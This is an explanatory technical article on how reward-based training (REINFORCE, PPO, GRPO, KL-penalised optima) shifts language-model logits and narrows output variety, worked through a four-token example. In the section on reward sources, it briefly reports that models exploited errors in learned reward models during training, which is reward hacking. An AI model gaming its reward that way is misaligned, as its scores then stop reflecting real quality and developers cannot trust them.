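# How rewards change the token probabilities of language models, and why variety is lost

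## How a language model scores every possible next token

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then train it further with rewards, which are scores for how good an answer is. A reward may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates their judgments, or from an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass. This later training has turned language models into useful assistants and made them much better at mathematics and programming. It also tends to make their answers more alike, so many people who ask for a joke or a plan get nearly the same one.

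Rewards change a model's token probabilities and reduce the variety of its writing by changing the scores it gives to possible next tokens, or pieces of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, which affect the writing only through those scores.

### From text to logits

A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the network, cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens that the model can output, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model therefore has a finite number of options at each step, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly with their length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations of twenty tokens.

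The network represents each token in the text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through many layers. In an operation called attention, each position takes in a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, with the largest weights on those that match it best. By the last layer, the vector at the final position can reflect the whole text so far, and the model needs only this vector to choose the next token.

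An output matrix then turns the vector into scores. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To score token *i*, the model multiplies that token's row *w* with the final vector *h*, entry by entry, and adds up the products, in some models with a constant *b* on top:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the output matrix and the vector the network produces. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with a vector of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5). A token with the row (2.0, 1.0) gets the logit 2.5, and a token with the row (−1.0, 0) gets −1.0. Real models have larger vectors and vocabularies. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes a small model whose vector has 768 entries and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so its output matrix has about 38.6 million numbers. Training can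 change a logit by changing the token's row or the network that produces the vector. Changing the network moves many logits together, because every row multiplies the same vector.

### From logits to a drawn token

Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

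*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text "The dog chased" is followed by "cat" with a logit of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 or "car" with 0.1. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

From here on, we use a slightly larger example, a position where only four tokens are possible, with probabilities A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.08 and D 0.02. Each token's logit is the natural logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all four. The constant can be any number, because adding it to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. If we choose the constant so that D has logit 0, the logits are 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A's logit is 0.69 higher than B's, and exp(0.69) is about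 2, so A is twice as probable as B.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, changing one token's logit changes every token's probability. If B's logit rises by 0.69 and the other logits stay the same, A and B both have a probability of 0.46, while C falls to 0.06 and D to 0.015. The ratios among A, C and D do not change.

The program that runs the model now draws a token. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.60, B if it is between 0.60 and 0.90, C if it is between 0.90 and 0.98, and D if it is above 0.98. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the whole computation on the longer text. The randomness comes from the draw, since the network's own calculation involves no chance under controlled conditions, as Hydari and Iqbal stress.

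Two common settings reshape the distribution before the draw. The first is temperature, a number *T* by which the program divides all the logits before applying softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every difference between logits and so squares every ratio between probabilities. Token A, which was twice as probable as B, becomes four times as probable, and A goes from 30 times as probable as D to 900 times. A temperature of 2 halves the differences between logits, which brings the probabilities closer together. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and programs pick that token every time when the temperature is exactly 0.

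Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens instead. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. It then sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the ones it kept so that they add up to 1. With *p* at 0.9, the program keeps A and B in the example and removes C and D.

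| | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.788 | 0.443 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.197 | 0.314 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.162 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

In a real vocabulary, the truncation removes a long tail of unlikely tokens, though it looks severe in an example with only four. If 40,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, their combined probability is 4 per cent, and an answer of a hundred tokens sampled without truncation will almost certainly include at least one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, found that the group worth keeping tends to range from a single token to about a thousand.

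*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that in ten small models, the top 2,000 logits fall almost exactly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. The slopes were around 1.4 to 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the tenth token has about 3 per cent of the most likely token's probability, and the hundredth has 0.1 per cent. Sorting random numbers can also produce such a line, so the line alone shows little about language. The steepness comes from training, since an untrained network's slope starts near 0.2.

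The last row of the table gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The four terms in the example are 0.31, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.08, which add up to about 0.95 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for four tokens its maximum is 1.39, when all are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices. Here that is 2.6, so a draw from this distribution is about as uncertain as a fair pick among two or three tokens.

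At most positions in real text, the next token is far more predictable than in the example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated for competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth, so the example's 0.95 would fall in the top fifth. The tokens in that fifth were often words that set the direction of the next step, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while word endings and pieces of formulas were nearly certain.

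### Why one token can redirect an answer

The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens and the four-token distribution holds at every position. The most likely answer, A repeated twenty times, then has a probability of about 1 in 27,000.

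Under the same assumption, entropies add up, so the whole answer has an entropy of 20 times 0.95, or 19 nats, which corresponds to about 170 million equally likely answers. At temperature 0.5, the entropy at each position falls only from 0.95 to 0.57 nats, but the effective number of answers falls to 96,000, a reduction by a factor of nearly 1,800. In real text, the distribution at each position depends on the earlier tokens, but the entropies still add up if each is averaged over the possible beginnings. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses this sum to define a "branching factor", the effective number of choices per token averaged over an answer, and reports that it is typically two to five times lower in models that have been through the later stages of training.

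The formula also shows why a small change can have large consequences. Every factor after position *t* depends on the token at *t*, so changing that token changes the distribution at every later step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where no token is drawn at random. The logits still differed in their last digits between runs, because the number of requests a server handles at once changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The runs produced 80 different texts in total. When the researchers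 removed the rounding differences, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A token can also affect much later predictions directly, as well as through the text that follows it. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied small models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models reason at greater length after opening with "Okay" or "Alright" than after "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 200 tokens of such reasoning, swapped only the first one and let the model continue. In the smallest model, using "To" in place of an opener associated with longer reasoning cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 per cent. A tenth of the later positions accounted for roughly 69 to 82 per cent of the difference in next-token distributions. When the researchers stopped the most sensitive positions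 from attending to the first token, the gap in reasoning length between the openers "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 per cent.

It is harder to measure whether a different token makes an answer better or worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, stopped a small reasoning model at one high-entropy position in each of 500 mathematics problems, tried every next token with a probability of at least 1 per cent, and sampled 128 continuations from each. The best and worst tokens at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average in how often they led to a correct answer. Some of that gap must be noise, because with 128 samples the standard error of a success rate near one half is over 4 points, and picking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the spread. But part of it seems to be real, since simple linear predictors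 using the model's internal vectors did better than chance at ranking tokens from problems they had not been trained on.

### Varied words and varied answers

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that most of the likely token swaps change only the surface of a text, while a few change its content. For example, a story in which Billy wakes up in a "hotel" will differ from one in which he wakes up in a "spaceship". The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions per task and looked for abrupt shifts in the likely final answer. They found at least one shift for 27 per cent of questions in one set of school mathematics problems, 43 per cent in a test of general knowledge, and 7 per cent in a task using short stories with two permitted endings.

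High entropy at a position is therefore weak evidence that the choice of token there affects the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model for which "company" and "company's" are both likely next tokens. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a change affects more than the wording. Researchers suppressed one seemingly unimportant word of a mathematics question inside the model and compared the responses. The substance of the reasoning changed in 29.4 per cent of cases and the final answer in 23.0 per cent. In the rest, the calculation stayed the same even if the wording changed.

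The four-token example can show exactly how the entropy over tokens differs from the entropy over meanings. Suppose A is "big", B is "large", C is "small" and D is "tiny", and nothing else in the answer depends on the choice. The token entropy is 0.95 nats. But A and B mean the same thing, and C and D nearly do, so there are only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) applies this calculation, called semantic entropy, to whole answers by adding up the probabilities of all answers that paraphrase one another and then computing the entropy over the resulting groups.

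In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time. The sentences varied, but 604 of the 750 responses compared time to a river. An earlier paper had described such responses as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that rivers dominate, but they dispute the two-cluster description because weavers appeared in only 13.6 per cent of their sample and many rarer images made up the rest.

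Answers can also vary when the average entropy per token is close to zero. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer in which the first token is an even choice between two plots and the other 99 follow with certainty. The average entropy is only 0.007 nats per token, but half the readers get one story and half get the other. A fall in token entropy is therefore not the same as a loss of different answers, though the two often occur together.

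### How far a model has moved, and the order of training

To compare a model before and after training one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over tokens drawn from a distribution *p*, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the token is under *p* than under *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

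The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. With the temperature-0.5 version of the example as *p* and the original as *q*, it is 0.105 nats. In the reverse order it is 0.164. With the top-p version first, it is also 0.105 nats, but with the original first it is infinite, because the positive probabilities of C and D are divided by zero. Reward training usually puts the new model first, which limits how much dropping alternatives can add to the divergence. A model that always chose A would be only log(1/0.60), or 0.51 nats, from the original. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that the first model writes.

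Training usually begins with text prediction on a very large collection of documents, where the model learns to give high probability to each actual next token. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence with the data first and the model second, an order that heavily penalises leaving out anything the data contain. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies the same objective to a smaller set of prompts with example answers, to teach the model to respond as an assistant would. Preference or reward training comes last. Some methods use pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In others, the model writes its own answers, a rater or an automatic check scores them, and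 training raises the average score, often with a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The score applies to the finished answer, so training has to convert it into changes in the logits at each token without an example to imitate.

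## How a reward for a whole answer changes the score of each token

Reinforcement learning trains a model by score, but nobody can differentiate the score with respect to the network's weights. If a test suite returns 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, the result does not indicate which logit to raise. The policy gradient avoids this problem because the only derivatives it needs are those of the model's own probabilities. (A "policy" is a system that chooses actions, which here are tokens.) Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the basic rule for networks with random outputs and named it REINFORCE.

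### From a reward to a gradient

Training tries to raise *J*, the average reward over all the answers *y* that the model might write to a prompt *x*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The reward *R* of a given answer is fixed, so the weights θ affect *J* only through the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

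$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is again an average over answers, weighted by how often the model writes them, so a program can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled answer, the program works out which change in the model's weights would make that answer more probable, then moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward.

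With rewards of 0 and 1, the rule would reinforce good answers and make no update for bad ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline *b* from the reward, so that an answer scoring below the baseline becomes less probable. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, which makes the term that *b* multiplies average to zero. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient for any baseline that does not depend on the answer drawn. The proof gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but in experiments a baseline that tracked recent rewards could greatly speed up learning. If *b* is the model's average reward for the prompt, then *R* − *b* is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than average.

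The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The advantage stands outside the sum and multiplies every token's term by the same number.

### What one draw does to the logits

At a single position, the log-probability of the drawn token *k* is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. Raising the token's own logit slightly increases the first part by the full amount and the second by a fraction *p* of it, for a net gain of 1 − *p*. Raising any other token's logit only increases the total, so it lowers the log-probability of *k* in proportion to that other token's probability. For a step size η and an advantage *a*, the update is therefore

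$$\Delta z_k = \eta\, a\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = -\eta\, a\, p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

Li (2025) points out in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that these changes always sum to zero. Rewarding one token therefore lowers the scores of all the other tokens, while penalizing it raises their scores, with the largest increases going to the most likely ones.

Return to the example with A at 0.60, B at 0.30, C at 0.08 and D at 0.02, and suppose that A and C lead to a correct answer with reward 1, while B and D lead to a wrong one with reward 0. The average reward is 0.68, so A and C have an advantage of 0.32, and B and D have one of −0.68. With a step size of 1, each possible draw changes the logits as follows:

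| Token drawn | How often | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C | Change to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.128 | −0.096 | −0.026 | −0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.408 | −0.476 | +0.054 | +0.014 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.192 | −0.096 | +0.294 | −0.006 |
| D | 0.02 | +0.408 | +0.204 | +0.054 | −0.666 |
| Average | | +0.192 | −0.204 | +0.026 | −0.014 |

A token's expected logit change is the step size times its probability times its advantage. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof. Before scaling by the step size, every draw subtracts the token's probability times the drawn token's advantage from the token's logit. A draw of the token itself also adds its full advantage. The subtracted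 amounts average to zero because advantages do, so only the added advantage remains, weighted by how often the token is drawn.

A and C are equally correct, but A's logit rises 7.5 times as much as C's because A was 7.5 times as probable to begin with. A single draw of C moves C's own logit more than twice as much as a draw of A moves A's, but C is rarely drawn. Most of A's gain, 0.122 out of 0.192, comes from draws of B, whose failures raise the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. A's successes lower C's logit by 0.015 on average. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that rewarding one token lowers the probability of every other token, including other good ones.

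C's logit rises, but its probability falls. According to a lemma in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the logarithm of a token's probability changes by the token's own logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.056, which is more than C's logit change of 0.026. One full step raises A from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowers B from 0.30 to 0.23 and C from 0.080 to 0.076. If training continued in very small steps of this average kind until the average reward reached 0.95, A's probability would be 0.91 and C's would be 0.04, half its starting value, even though nothing in the reward favours A over C.

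Real training uses samples, so its results depend partly on chance. Eight draws from this distribution contain no C about half the time (0.92 to the eighth power is 0.51), and a correct token with a probability of one in a million would practically never receive a reward of its own. Williams describes an early two-action algorithm of this family that always ends up choosing only one action. Its average step favours the better action, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one.

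### What shared weights change

The explanation so far assumes that each logit can change independently, as if the model kept a separate table of scores for every possible text. Cui and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for their proposition. Li's formulas likewise describe the change the algorithm is meant to produce, but the actual change depends on the network's weights.

The output matrix shows one effect of sharing. To raise a token's logit, the update adds a multiple of the network's final vector *h* to the token's row. But the same row also scores the token in every other text. Where the network produces a different vector *h′*, this part of the update changes the logits by

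$$\Delta z'_i = \Delta z_i \,(h \cdot h')$$

where Δ*z* is the change the algorithm asked for at the original position. The vectors in real models often point in similar directions. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found averages of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. At a similarity of 0.6, and with vectors of equal length, the second text gets 60 per cent of the change that the first one gets. Tomihari proves that if no two vectors have a negative dot product, this part of a rewarded update always favours the sampled token most, whatever the other text is. Rewarding "However" in one solution therefore tends to raise "However" in unrelated ones.

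The update also changes the deeper layers, and therefore the vector. This part of the update can distinguish between contexts, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on it. It can also weaken the competition between A and C, because if the two tokens have similar rows, a change in the vector that raises A's logit also raises C's. So the factor of 7.5 is exact only for the table of separate scores, and I would not expect to measure it in a real network. The advantage of frequent tokens has a more robust cause, which is that A appears far more often than C in the model's own samples, and this affects any method that learns from them.

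### Why every token gets the same credit

Suppose a model solves a problem in 400 tokens, makes a mistake at token 120 and corrects it at token 200. The final answer is right, so the advantage is positive, and the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Yao and colleagues found cases like this in training, where a model first wrote incorrect code and then repaired it. Working out which tokens should get credit for the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

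*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a database query and gets only the selected column wrong. The query loses the reward for a correct result but earns other rewards, and the total is positive. Because all tokens share one advantage, training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column.

This crude rule can work because its effects average out over many samples. A token that makes no difference to success appears at the same rate in good and bad answers, so the increases and decreases in its score cancel. A token that often causes failure appears more in bad answers, so its score falls overall. Williams proved that the average update also follows the gradient when a single reward comes at the end of a sequence of steps. But Williams found learning especially slow in this case, because the method works by "spreading credit or blame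 uniformly over all past times".

The same advantage changes a drawn token's logit more if the token was less likely, because the change is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, the logit rises by 0.40 for a token with a probability of 0.60, but by 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Wang, Yu and colleagues found almost no entropy at about half the positions in the reasoning they measured, so the logits of word endings and routine symbols barely change. Most of the change is in words that could easily have been different, whether or not they affected the result.

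Several methods try to score tokens more precisely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for robots and video games. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the final reward from each intermediate point. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after the slip, the slip gets an advantage of −0.2 even though the answer turns out right. This helps only if the prediction is good, and *VinePPO* (2024) found it biased in a mathematics model. The VinePPO method restarts the model from intermediate points and averages the results of the new continuations, which is more reliable but requires generating more text. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead uses the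 derivatives of a learned reward model to estimate which token changes would raise the score. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that giving every token the same score is still common because it is simple and scales well.

### Comparing answers within a group

The advantage requires an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. PPO gets its baseline from the second network, which is often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with a simpler calculation called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

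$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that three of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484, or −0.77. Every token in an answer receives that answer's value. The sizes depend on how hard the prompt is for the model:

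| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets seven times the weight of each success on an easy one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Cui and colleagues, who sampled eight answers per prompt, dropped such groups, and the GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also requires at least one right and one wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help token C in the example, because it multiplies all four average logit changes by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 7.5.

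The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A token in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a correct answer of 100. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* instead divides by the combined length of all the answers in the group, which gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it.

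### Limiting the size of a change

Generating answers is slow, so developers usually take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the same data often produced destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks, for every drawn token, the ratio between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer:

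$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, a_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, a_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest limit. GRPO uses the same device. At the first step the ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, because the clipped term no longer changes with the weights. A token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum preserves corrections. If a good token's ratio has dropped to 0.7, the objective uses 0.7 and still pushes the token back up.

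In the four-token example, A's probability can rise from 0.60 to 0.72 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but C's can rise only from 0.08 to 0.096. This difference also affects entropy. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself, so updates for other tokens can still push a probability past its threshold through the shared weights.

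Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. The choice of ε varies widely for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an ε of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of its reasoning model. This allows an elevenfold increase and sets no lower limit, since a ratio cannot be negative. According to the report, low values cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while high values can make training unstable.

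### Where the reward comes from

This works with any number assigned to an answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) argues that training on human feedback and training on automatic checks differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for human feedback. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of many prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single score instead of logits. Its training minimises

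$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers the higher one. The raters themselves agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the scores summarise fairly noisy judgments.

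In the last step, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO changed the token probabilities. OpenAI also subtracted a KL penalty from each token's reward. The penalty was β times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability in the fine-tuned model. It discourages the model from drifting towards text that the reward model scores too highly, and β determines which distribution would be optimal.

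Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer instead of a learned reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, the program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran generated code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for following the required format. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO turned the scores into advantages. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit errors in such reward models during large-scale training, which is known as reward hacking.

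Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers often combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeek-R1 with checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. Another DeepSeek model provided the preferences for training the helpfulness model, judging each of the 66,000 retained pairs four times. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

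The source of the reward also affects how training treats two equally good answers. A correctness check gives both a 1, so any tendency to favour one comes from the update itself, as with A and C. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify the difference. If four answers in a group score 0.51 and four score 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong.

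## What a reward asks for at each position, and how to apply it during generation

The KL penalty slows training down, and it also gives each prompt a single best distribution. Without the penalty, average reward is the only goal, so all distributions that put all their probability on top-scoring answers are equally good, whether they contain one such answer or a thousand. The best distribution under the penalty has a simple formula, which also gives an ideal logit for every token. A program can therefore try to apply these logits while the model writes, without changing the weights.

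### The best trade-off between reward and divergence

For one prompt, the goal is the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since *R* equals β log exp(*R*/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)}$$

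The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

and turns the objective into β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum.

In the four-token example, A and C have a reward of 1, and B and D have a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probabilities of A and C by exp(2), or 7.39, and leaves those of B and D unchanged. The products are 4.43, 0.30, 0.59 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 5.34, gives the third column below.

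| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00 |
| Average reward | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

A is 7.5 times as probable as C in every column, because the reward multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. C rises to 0.11 here, whereas the unpenalised updates in the previous section cut it to 0.04 at nearly the same average reward. But the optimum leaves the reference model's imbalance between A and C unchanged, which is one way mode collapse can arise.

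*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*R*/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π\* is the posterior. In the example, the reference model's odds of a right answer are 0.68 to 0.32, or about 2.1 to 1. The evidence multiplies these odds by 7.39, which gives 15.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The evidence is equally strong for A and C, so the odds between them stay the same.

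Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximising reward alone collapses the distribution. They prefer to choose a target distribution first and then approximate it. The mathematics does not show whether this particular target is a good one. The reference model's spread is of little use to someone who needs the single best answer, and a user who wants ten different answers could reward the differences directly. Staying close to the reference model is easier to justify when the reward is unreliable.

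### The ideal logit

The formula for π\* gives the probabilities of whole answers. To find how probable token *v* should be after the text *s*, add up π\* over all the answers that begin with *s* and then *v*. The result is proportional to the reference probability of *v* times the average of exp(*R*/β) over everything the reference model might write afterwards. Taking the logarithm of that average and multiplying by β gives the token's value:

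$$Q(s, v) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s, v\big]$$

The ideal logit is then the reference logit plus the value divided by β:

$$z^*_v = z^{\text{ref}}_v + Q(s, v)/\beta$$

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the value in this known result conveniently depends only on the frozen reference model. A program could estimate the value by letting that model finish the text many times after every candidate token. That would be far too slow for ordinary use, so practical methods train a second model, or reuse an existing one, to predict the value.

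### Adding the value while the model writes

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) treat the reward as a yes-or-no attribute of the finished text, such as whether it is formal. They label complete texts, give every beginning of a text the label of the whole, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the beginning alone. During generation, the program appends each of the language model's 200 most likely next tokens in turn to the text, and the classifier estimates how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. The program multiplies these estimates by the model's probabilities, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws a token.

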